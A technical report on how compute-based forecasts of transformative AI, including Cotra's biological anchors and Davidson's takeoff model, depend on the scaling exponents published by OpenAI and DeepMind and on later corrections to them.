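# How far compute-based AI timeline forecasts depend on a few published scaling exponents

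## What is a compute-based timeline model, and where do exponents enter it?

A compute-based timeline model forecasts when AI will reach some level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much compute, or computer arithmetic, it would take to train such a system, and uses the growth in available compute to estimate the year when there will be enough. The usual target is transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on the world would be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Forecasters can't measure the compute needed for a system that hasn't been built, so they extrapolate from smaller ones, along curves whose steepness depends on a single number, the exponent. These exponents come from a small number of published curve fits, and an error in one can carry through to the forecasts that rely on it.

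Computation is a convenient measure because it has units, unlike "algorithms" and "data", as Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI trends, noted in a 2022 guide to one such model. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* adds a stronger premise, that the availability of useful compute is the most important factor in determining progress. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect advanced AI to arrive suddenly, doubt this. As the blog Astral Codex Ten describes their view, someone may find a new kind of AI that works much better than today's neural networks, which would make calculations about compute irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that no such breakthrough had happened by early 2026, though a compute-based model would not predict one anyway.

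In the best-known example, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used the human brain and its evolution to make six rough estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. She weighted and combined the estimates, projected when a developer could afford that much computation, and arrived at a median date of about 2050.

Epoch's Direct Approach does not use biology. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much computation a language model would need to write so much like a human expert that a trained judge would need a very long sample to tell their writing apart. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* converts the answer into a median arrival year of 2029 under its default settings.

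Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required and added an economic model in which AI systems gradually take over the research that improves AI. He wanted to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, and his median was about three years. His model put full automation at 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's framework.

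### Training, loss and power laws

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer runs the network on an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes this process as "a massive amount of trial-and-error". Language models train on text split into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, and learn to predict the next token.

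Loss is the score for that prediction, and lower is better. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has twice the loss of a model that always gives it one in two. Loss on real text never falls to zero, because even a perfect reader cannot always know what a writer will say next. The lowest achievable loss is called the irreducible loss, and any loss above that is the reducible loss.

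Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP, whereas FLOP/s measures the speed of the chips. For language models, Barnett and Besiroglu use the rule FLOP = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because, for each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

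A power law has the form y = k·x^p, where the coefficient k sets the level and the exponent p sets how strongly y responds to x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + p·log x, so a power law plots as a straight line with slope p on axes where every step is a factor of ten. Forecasters call such a step an order of magnitude, or OOM.

Suppose that a model with one billion parameters does best with 20 billion tokens, and that the best number of tokens grows as parameters^p. The slope p then determines how much compute it takes to train a model 100 times as large. If p = 1, the tokens also grow a hundredfold, to 2 trillion, and training takes 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If p = 0.5, the tokens grow only tenfold, to 200 billion, and training takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Both slopes give the same compute for the one-billion-parameter model, but their estimates differ by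 one OOM for a model two OOMs larger.

Researchers estimate the exponent p by training many models of different sizes and fitting a line to the results. Kaplan and colleagues did this at OpenAI, as did Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose fit is now known as Chinchilla. The forecaster then extends the line far beyond the largest model trained.

### Distance divided by speed

Physical computation isn't the whole supply, since algorithms improve too. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with the software of 2025 might do the work of ten FLOP with the software of 2020. Write R for the effective compute that a transformative system requires, C for the effective compute in today's largest training run, and g for yearly growth in OOMs. Then, with logarithms to base ten,

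years until arrival = (log R − log C) / g

All three models share this structure, whatever detail they add. For each year, Epoch AI's interactive model multiplies algorithmic gain, investment and FLOP per dollar, and it counts TAI as achieved in the first year when the product exceeds the requirement. Davidson multiplies the same quantities. Because these quantities are multiplied, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates.

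Davidson's simplest calculation divides the gap between 20% automation and full automation, about 4 OOMs of effective compute, by an average speed of about 0.5 OOMs a year from human investment alone, which gives eight years. That speed is a sum of growth rates. He expects software to double about every 2.2 years, and FLOP per dollar and world spending on AI computation to each double about every three years at first. Together these give 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.10, or about a third of an OOM a year (own arithmetic). Davidson's figure for the later years is a little higher, about 0.4, presumably because he expects chips to improve faster over time. His figure for the early years is higher still, about 0.7, because developers can then devote a growing share of the world's chips to the largest training run.

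An error in the requirement affects the forecast differently from an error in the growth rate. If the true requirement is ten times what the forecaster thought, the extra OOM adds two years at half an OOM a year, whether the original distance was four OOMs or twelve. If g is 0.4 instead of 0.5, every OOM takes 2.5 years instead of two, so the whole wait grows by a quarter, from 8 years to 10 over four OOMs and from 24 to 30 over twelve.

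According to Astral Codex Ten, which relies on a comparison by John Crox, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year in Epoch's data. At those rates, an increase of twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs), the figure the blog uses, would take about 22 and 12 years respectively (own arithmetic). Cotra would have had to overstate the compute requirement by more than five OOMs to produce the same ten-year gap through that error alone.

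Cotra's choice of horizon length, meaning how much experience the model needs for one training data point, matters more than Astral Codex Ten allows when it concludes that the choice has little effect compared with growth in compute. Her median requirements for brain-sized neural networks run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP depending on the horizon, and at 3.6-fold growth a year, those seven orders of magnitude take more than twelve years to cover. The choice appears to matter little in the final forecast because, as Astral Codex Ten itself observes, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out in the average.

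Growth in these models is rarely constant, so the delay from adding an order of magnitude (OOM) to the compute requirement depends on the growth rate around the time the original requirement is met. In Davidson's simple calculation, that rate is about 0.4 OOMs a year, so one more OOM adds 2.5 years, compared with the two years that the average rate would suggest. When he lets AI systems contribute to research, growth is fastest near the end, and the extra OOM adds little time. Limits on growth have the opposite effect. Epoch AI caps both algorithmic gains and the share of world output that anyone will spend on a training run, so a requirement just out of reach when the caps bind can take decades to meet. This probably helps explain why the interactive model's forecast is so skewed, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084.

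### The pivot rule

How far does the requirement move when someone revises an exponent? It helps to write the power law so that the known point is visible:

y = y0·(x/x0)^p

Here x0 is a scale at which researchers have data and y0 is the value they found there. That point is the pivot. Taking logarithms gives log y = log y0 + p·log(x/x0). Hold the pivot still, change p by an amount Δp, and

change in log y = Δp × log(x/x0)

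Revising an exponent shifts y, in orders of magnitude (OOMs), by exactly the size of the revision times the number of OOMs extrapolated. For example, a revision of 0.2 extrapolated over five OOMs moves y by 0.2 × 5 = 1 OOM, a factor of ten. At half an OOM of growth a year, that shifts the forecast by two years.

The same revision changes y by a factor of only 1.6 at one OOM from the pivot. Noise in a handful of training runs can easily hide a difference of that size. An exponent can therefore fit the available data well and still leave a long extrapolation very uncertain. More data at the same small scales reduces that uncertainty less than one expensive run at a larger scale.

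In the plain form y = k·x^p, the coefficient k is the value of y at x = 1. If a forecaster changes p but keeps k fixed, the line pivots about a model with a single parameter, where nobody has any data. Suppose the measurements lie around 10^9 parameters and the forecast concerns 10^12. Revising the exponent by 0.2 moves y by 0.6 OOMs if the line pivots about the measurements, but by 2.4 OOMs if k is held fixed. A new fit normally changes k and p together, so combining the new exponent with the old coefficient gives a line that fits neither set of data.

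Loss laws must first be inverted, because they give the loss reached with a given amount of compute, and a forecaster needs the compute required to reach a given loss. If reducible loss falls as compute^(−γ), then cutting it tenfold takes 1/γ OOMs of compute. For language models γ is small, so a small error in γ causes a large error in the compute estimate. The tenfold cut takes 6.7 OOMs at γ = 0.15 and 5.9 at γ = 0.17, so a revision of only 0.02 changes the estimate by about 0.8 OOMs.

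### Requirement, acceleration and speed

What an error does to the date depends on where in the skeleton the exponent sits.

Data and loss exponents help to set the requirement R. The data exponent, a, is the power in "training data grows as parameters^a". Cotra uses it, inside a longer formula, to get from the size of a brain-scale network to the amount of experience the network needs. She writes it α, which invites confusion, because loss laws use α for something else. The law that Barnett and Besiroglu take from Hoffmann and colleagues is

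L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, E is its irreducible part, and A and B are coefficients. One term shrinks as the model gains parameters and the other as it sees more tokens. The interactive model sets α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If a developer divides compute between model size and data in the best way, both terms shrink at the same rate, and the two exponents combine into the compute exponent γ = αβ/(α + β), which comes to about 0.15 with these values (own arithmetic). A mistake in any of these exponents lengthens or shortens the distance. It adds or removes a block of years and leaves the speed alone.

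Returns to research, r, affect the speed and, through it, the acceleration. Efficiency doubles r times when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson estimates from historical data that r is about 5 for hardware, measured as FLOP per dollar, and about 1.25 for software. The software figure rests partly on his estimate of how fast software spending has grown, which he calls "shaky". Under this power law, if cumulative spending grows at x% a year, efficiency grows at r·x%. Cumulative hardware spending that grows at 17% a year would improve FLOP per dollar by 85% a year, and software spending that grows at 25% would improve software by about 31%. If Davidson had used 4 for hardware instead of 5, FLOP per dollar would improve by 68% a year instead of 85%.

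The hardware figure applies only after a delay, because past spending slows the growth of the cumulative total. Davidson finds that if annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending growth takes about eight years to exceed 10%.

The exponent r matters more once AI systems do part of the research. Better software then supplies more research input, which produces better software, and r determines how strongly each improvement contributes to the next. A forecaster who gets r wrong can misjudge both the initial rate of progress and whether progress speeds up.

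A scaling law raises a quantity such as parameters or spending to a power. Growth over time instead follows y = y0·10^(g·t), with time in the exponent, so the yearly growth rate g is not strictly a scaling exponent. This growth plots as a straight line only if the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear. The pivot rule still holds, with years as the distance, so an error of 0.1 OOMs a year moves y by two OOMs over twenty years. Errors of that size are quite possible. For the efficiency of computer-vision algorithms, the interactive model cites a central estimate of 0.4 OOMs a year and an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. Some estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on scaling exponents, because researchers need a loss law to convert a better score into compute saved. In those cases, revising one exponent can change both the estimated compute required and the estimated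 rate of progress toward it.

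## Where do the scaling exponents come from, and how firmly are they measured?

The best-known scaling exponents for language models come from two sets of training runs, published by OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022. Both teams studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI concluded that most of any increase in compute should go to the model, while DeepMind concluded that it should be split about evenly. Later work has mostly supported DeepMind, although the DeepMind equation used in Epoch AI's loss-based forecast contained a fitting error.

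The best model size N for a given compute budget C can be written as N ∝ C^s, where ∝ means "is proportional to" and s is the model-size exponent. Compute is 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens, so D ∝ C^(1−s). At s = 0.73, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as many tokens. The data exponent a is then (1 − s)/s. Many scaling papers use the letter a for the exponent called s here.

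### OpenAI's fits

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude embedding parameters, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, because the results lined up better without them. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Most runs used a batch size of about half a million tokens, which is the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. Most also used the same schedule for the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. The rate rose over the first 3,000 adjustments, called warmup, and then declined slowly.

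The team found the model size that reached the lowest loss at each of many compute budgets, then plotted those sizes against compute on logarithmic axes. After they corrected for batch size, the slope s was 0.73, so the text needed grows as model size raised to a data exponent of about 0.37. A model 100 times larger therefore needs only about 5.5 times as much text.

The same paper has a second relation between data and model size, which estimates how much text a model needs to avoid overfitting, or learning quirks of its training set that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues set the acceptable penalty from overfitting at about 0.02 of loss, the variation they saw between otherwise identical runs, and found that the minimum amount of text needed to stay within it grows as N^0.74. They cautioned that following this rule does not usually make the best use of compute. Even 0.74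 depends on the fit, since the exponents they measured separately for parameters and data give a ratio of 0.076/0.095, or 0.80. A forecaster could take a data exponent of 0.37, 0.74 or 0.80 from the same paper.

These two relations cannot both hold at very large scales. Avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as C^0.54, but under the compute-optimal split it grows only as about C^0.26. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their loss predictions would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 10^24 FLOP, and expected their laws to fail at or before that point. They cautioned that the point could move by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. They also had no solid theory for any of the laws, and so no good way to tell when to trust them.

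### DeepMind's three methods

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They suspected that Kaplan's fixed learning-rate schedule had made short runs look worse than they should have, so they matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also counted every parameter, including embeddings. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens in three ways.

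For the envelope method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" trained each model size for four different lengths and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 compute levels, it picked the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and the number of tokens used. A power-law fit of those sizes against compute gave an exponent of s = 0.50.

The IsoFLOP method holds compute fixed. For each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes, using more text for the smaller ones. Loss was high at both extremes, because a very small model can't make full use of so much text and a very large one is trained on too little. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the lowest point, and those points gave s = 0.49.

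The parametric method fits the loss law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from both sets of runs. Hoffmann and colleagues reported α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and calculated s = 0.46 from them. The implied data exponent is about 1.2, compared with 1.00 from the envelope method and 1.04 from IsoFLOP. When they repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on two other datasets, they got s = 0.50 for C4, a web collection, and s = 0.53 for GitHub code.

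DeepMind then tested the result at a larger scale. Using the same compute as for Gopher, its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, it trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-like questions, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The comparison is strong evidence against Kaplan's split. It is much weaker evidence on whether the data exponent is 0.95 or 1.2, because the three methods gave best sizes for Gopher's compute budget ranging from 40 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained only one new model at that scale.

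The DeepMind data also showed some curvature. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of the frontier, the slopes differed. They thought they might still be overestimating the best size for large models, which would mean that the true data exponent rises with scale. A forecaster who extends a single straight line must assume this curvature is unimportant.

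### From the loss equation to the exponents

The parametric equation is the most useful of DeepMind's results for a forecaster, because it gives both the data exponent and the compute exponent. Suppose a developer holds C = 6ND fixed and makes the model 1% larger, which means training on about 1% less text. The parameter term A/N^α falls by about α%, and the data term B/D^β rises by about β%. At the best split, the gain and the loss cancel:

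α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

D^β is therefore proportional to N^α, and

D ∝ N^(α/β)

The data exponent is α/β. Since C = 6ND, compute grows as N^(1 + α/β), and turning that around gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

The balance condition also fixes the ratio between the two loss terms, so along the best path the whole reducible loss falls as N^(−α). Substituting for N gives

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The data exponent rises with α and falls with β, while γ rises with both. An error in β alone therefore changes the estimates of both how much text a model of a given size needs and how much compute it takes to reach a given loss.

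### What the replication found

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the parametric fit. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published scatter plot, reading model size and compute from each point's position and loss from its colour. They dropped five runs that the equation fitted badly and refitted it to the other 240. The new value of α, 0.3478, was close to the original, but β rose from 0.2849 to 0.3658.

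| Fit | α | β | Model-size exponent s | Data exponent a | Compute exponent γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded values in the paper | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.154 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded values | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 0.46 | 1.19 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.178 |

*The last three columns are own arithmetic from α and β.*

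Rounding was one of two mistakes that made the published equation fit poorly. The paper reports β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give the unrounded value, 0.2849. Using 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 10^11 tokens. The rounding hardly changes γ, but it makes the predicted losses noticeably less accurate because the coefficient B was fitted with the unrounded exponent.

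The more serious mistake was in the fitting program, which searches for the values that bring the equation closest to the data. DeepMind's team averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made the result so small that the program stopped before it reached the best values. One of the lead authors confirmed this after the replication appeared.

The early stop also explains the paper's very narrow confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues put s between 0.454 and 0.455. Researchers estimate such a range by refitting the equation to many random resamples of the data and measuring how much the estimate varies. DeepMind's refits also stopped early, so the estimates barely varied. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind probably had fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues' 80% interval for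 s is about 50 times wider and corresponds to a data exponent between roughly 0.87 and 1.04 (this report's calculation).

Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the model DeepMind built. The original parametric fit implied that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale was about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. But for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with their fit.

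The refit also has weaknesses. The plot's colours give loss only to within about 0.01, and the recovered runs are a little over half of the original set. The five dropped runs, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, matter more than the replication suggests. Including them raises β to 0.452 and gives an α of 0.345, which together imply a data exponent of 0.76 (own arithmetic). Besiroglu and colleagues print s = 0.512 for this version, but the exponents printed beside it give 0.567. If those exponents are right, including five of the 245 runs changes the data exponent by about 0.2.

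### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule for the discrepancy, but two later teams tested this and found that it explained little or nothing. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) pointed instead to the embeddings missing from Kaplan's parameter counts. Embeddings make up about half of a small model with ten million other parameters, but almost none of a very large one. Counts that leave them out therefore grow faster than total counts, and a line fitted to small models is too steep.

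To see whether this was enough to explain the gap, they used the Chinchilla equation to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, and counted parameters the way Kaplan had. The curves gave s = 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with the replication's, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny real models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got s = 0.49 when they counted embedding parameters and 0.74 when they didn't.

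*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports a similar value for spiking networks, which pass signals as discrete pulses. With Kaplan's way of counting parameters, s is 0.748 from an IsoFLOP fit and 0.745 from a parametric one. The two estimates agree closely, but the parameter count could bias both.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the differences one by one. They did more than 900 training runs on two web datasets, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. With Kaplan's settings, they got s = 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on the other, close to the 0.88 Kaplan found before correcting for batch size. Counting the computation in the final layer, which turns the network's output into token probabilities, lowered s to 0.70.

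Next they shortened the warmup, making it proportional to model size, which gave s = 0.60. Kaplan's warmup was so long that small models had to train past their best stopping point to finish it. This inflated the amount of text used at small budgets, so as budgets grew, the amount of text seemed to grow slowly and model size quickly. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, the change DeepMind had thought essential, moved s only to 0.57. Finally they dropped the decay and tuned the batch size, learning rate and one other optimizer setting for each model size. Kaplan's large batches had left small models with only a few hundred weight updates each. After this tuning, s was 0.50 on one dataset and 0.52 on the other.

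The two explanations overlap but give different weight to parameter counting. Pearce and Song started from an exponent of 0.73, which already included Kaplan's batch-size correction, and found that counting all parameters explained most of the drop to 0.50. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected exponent and had to account for training settings as well. Both explanations support an exponent near 0.5 for well-trained models when all parameters are counted.

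Porian's intermediate results show that a close fit does not guarantee an accurate exponent. At every stage, as the exponent fell from 0.86 to 0.50, the fitted line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of model size. The confidence intervals were also narrow. On one dataset, the interval was 0.82 to 0.85 with Kaplan's settings and 0.49 to 0.50 with the tuned ones. Those intervals reflect noise between runs, but not the much larger effect of a bad warmup or an incomplete parameter count.

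Pearce and Song also explained why Kaplan's compute exponent, 0.057 before the batch-size correction, looks so much smaller than Chinchilla's. Apart from the effects of embeddings and small models, the two differ because Kaplan's equation has no irreducible loss. Its exponent therefore describes how fast the total loss falls, while Chinchilla's γ describes only the reducible part. If the total loss is 2.7 and 1.8 of it is irreducible, only a third can shrink, so a γ of 0.178 for that third looks like an exponent of about 0.059 for the total (own arithmetic). The two numbers are therefore compatible, but a forecaster who substitutes one for the other will get a very wrong answer. Pearce and Song list 0.178 as Chinchilla's exponent, but that value comes from the replication's constants, and the original constants give 0.155.

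### How easily the exponents move

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts listed in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard formula gives for the same network designs. Refitting with either set of counts, or with a third set from a modified formula, made no meaningful difference to the exponents.

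They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same constant, between 0.001 and 1,000, mostly changed the coefficient A rather than α. Random noise mainly made the estimates less certain. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters affected α more, because 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model but barely changes the largest. As the added constant went from −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481. Stretching the range of sizes changed α in inverse proportion, so if the counts overstate the spread between small and large models by 25% on a logarithmic scale, α comes out 20% too low.

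Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that Chinchilla's results withstand sizable errors, which is fair for a developer who wants to know roughly how much text to use. A long-range forecast is more sensitive to such errors. With β held at the replication's value, the range of α from the added constants would put the data exponent anywhere from 0.54 to 1.31 (own arithmetic). Simple miscounting could not plausibly cause the largest of these distortions, but leaving out embeddings is the same kind of error, and Kaplan's team did that deliberately.

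*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), which includes a reanalysis of DeepMind's runs, questions the form of the Chinchilla equation as well as the numbers in it. It reports that in nearly all cases the fitted values changed with the range of data used. In one comparison, the equation fitted 30 to 40 times worse than flexible methods that assume no particular equation. Forecasters still need an equation of some kind, however, to extrapolate beyond the range of the data.

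*Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla equation with an alternative on Farseer, a separate collection of training runs. When both equations were fitted to the full set of runs, their errors far outside the fitted range were similar, at 2.46 for Chinchilla and 2.32 for the alternative. When they were fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of runs, the Chinchilla equation's error rose to 9.82, while the alternative's was 1.57.

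The fitted exponents also depend on which runs the researchers choose. If every model in a study trains on 100 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and their separate effects on the loss cannot be identified, however many runs there are. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) identifies published fits with this design. It also describes a fit used to recommend 0.12 to 0.68 tokens per parameter, although the runs behind it used between 7.57 and 488. The IsoFLOP method avoids this problem by varying the ratio, but it fits a symmetrical parabola to a loss curve that may be asymmetrical, so the fitted minimum can sit to one side of the true one. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases of this sort.

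A more optimistic view is that the exponents are universal, or nearly so. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the best model size grows as C^(1/2) and that loss falls as C^(−1/6), and finds both patterns in DeepMind's runs and in Farseer. The data exponent would then be exactly 1 and γ would be about 0.167, roughly midway between the original fit and the replication. If the theory is right, forecasters can treat the exponents as known and concentrate on the coefficients. So far its support comes from existing runs, which cover so few orders of magnitude that a slope of 0.167 is hard to distinguish from 0.155 or 0.178.

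### Exponents outside language

A transformative system might learn by acting in an environment as well as by predicting text. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured how performance scales in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. Game scores do not rise smoothly with compute. For example, an agent may need a lot of skill to score its first 10 points in a shooting game and not much more to reach 20. The team therefore measured performance as the least compute that any model in the same family would need to reach the same score. This measure followed a power law in model size and in the amount of experience.

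Hilton and colleagues trained agents on three simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task of recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The model-size exponent s was between 0.40 and 0.65 for Procgen, about 0.76 for Dota 2, and between 0.66 and 0.80 for MNIST. This spread is close to that among the published language fits. Hilton and colleagues say that s might be about 0.5 in every domain if researchers measured it carefully enough, but they call their own evidence inconclusive. Like Kaplan, they had used a single training run for many compute budgets, because separate runs with separate schedules would have cost too much.

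The coefficients differed far more. Except in the digit task, the best model for a given amount of compute was consistently smaller than in language or image modelling, in some cases by several orders of magnitude. This difference matters a great deal to a forecaster who starts from a model's size, and revising the exponent would not reveal it. If s = 0.5 and the best model for each compute budget is ten times smaller than in language, a model of any given size needs 100 times as much compute (own arithmetic).

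Hilton and colleagues suspected that longer horizons were responsible, meaning that an agent waits longer to find out whether an action was good. In the digit task, they artificially varied the horizon from 1 step to 256, which mostly changed the coefficient rather than the exponent. This somewhat supports Cotra's decision to treat horizon length as a multiplier on the data requirement, though the evidence comes from a toy problem.

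### How many independent measurements are there?

Data exponents in the table are own arithmetic except for Kaplan's 0.74. For reinforcement learning, "data" means interactions with the environment.

| Fit | Training runs used | Model-size exponent s | Data exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-optimal split | Their own | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting relation | Their own | – | 0.74 |
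| Hoffmann and colleagues, envelope method | Their own | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP method | Their own | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, parametric method | Their own | 0.46 | about 1.2 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, GitHub code | Their own | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Hoffmann's | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers included | Hoffmann's | 0.57 | 0.76 |
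| Pearce and Song, all parameters | Their own | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Pearce and Song, embeddings left out | Their own | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Porian and colleagues, Kaplan's settings | Their own | 0.84–0.86 | 0.16–0.20 |
| Porian and colleagues, corrected | Their own | 0.50–0.52 | 0.93–1.01 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | Hoffmann's and Farseer | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, embeddings left out | Its authors' own | 0.75 | 0.34 |
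| Hilton and colleagues, Procgen | Their own | 0.40–0.65 | 0.54–1.50 |
| Hilton and colleagues, Dota 2 | Their own | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Hilton and colleagues, MNIST | Their own | 0.66–0.80 | 0.25–0.52 |

Other developers have also published fits. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, Google's team for the PaLM 2 language model found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found roughly the same, though the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality text. If quality can change the best ratio, a developer who improves data quality while scaling up will measure a different slope from one who keeps quality fixed.

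For language models with full parameter counts, about half a dozen sets of runs support a data exponent near 1: Hoffmann's, Porian's, Pearce and Song's, Google's, DeepSeek's and Farseer. This is reasonably good evidence, but the studies are not fully independent, because they mostly train similar networks on similar text and several borrow DeepMind's methods. Porian and colleagues also knew the value they were trying to recover, which may have influenced when they stopped looking for corrections, even though each correction makes sense by itself.

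The loss exponents α, β and γ rest on much less evidence. Hoffmann's original fit, the replication and the 2025 robustness study all use the same few hundred runs, so comparing them only tests how to analyse one experiment. Farseer provides a second set of runs, and the theory that predicts γ = 1/6 appears consistent with both sets. The people who study the exponents and those who use them in forecasts also overlap. Besiroglu and Barnett had built a forecast on Hoffmann's equation a year before they helped to correct it, and Kaplan's paper thanks both Cotra and Hilton for discussions and comments on drafts.

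All of these runs also used far less compute than the training runs in the forecasts. The largest budget in Hoffmann's IsoFLOP analysis was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and Chinchilla used about 6 × 10^23. Cotra's median requirements for brain-sized networks start at about 10^31, more than seven orders of magnitude above Chinchilla.

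## How much does the biological anchors forecast move when its data exponent changes?

The Chinchilla results support a data exponent of about 1, compared with 0.8 in Cotra's model. Changing only the exponent raises the compute needed to train a brain-sized network by about half an order of magnitude (OOM), which delays the forecast by one or two years under her growth assumptions. The results also imply that a model of any given size needs far more data than she assumed. Raising the coefficient to correct for this adds about two more OOMs, roughly four times the effect of changing the exponent.

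### Cotra's formula

Cotra estimates training compute as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^a

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person handles in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. Cotra bases her estimate of F on the human brain. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, she explained that each synapse fires about once a second and does perhaps one to ten operations each time, which comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. She then multiplies this by ten, mainly because designed things tend to be less efficient than evolved ones, which gives a median for F of about 10^16.

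Cotra derives P, the number of parameters, from F. Today's networks typically perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run, and she expects a transformative model to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. From these ranges she chooses a ratio of about 30 operations per parameter per second. Dividing F by this ratio gives a median P of about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.

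H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience make up one data point. A language model gets feedback on its prediction after every word, while a model that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before it gets feedback on whether it won. In the short-horizon version of the forecast, H lies between 1 and 1,000 seconds, with a median of about 32.

F × H is the compute spent on one data point, and K·P^a is the number of data points. The printed formula includes the operations needed to run the model but omits those needed to adjust its parameters. Under the 6ND rule, adjusting the parameters takes twice as many operations as running the model. Including the omitted operations would triple every estimate, about the same effect as raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 (own arithmetic).

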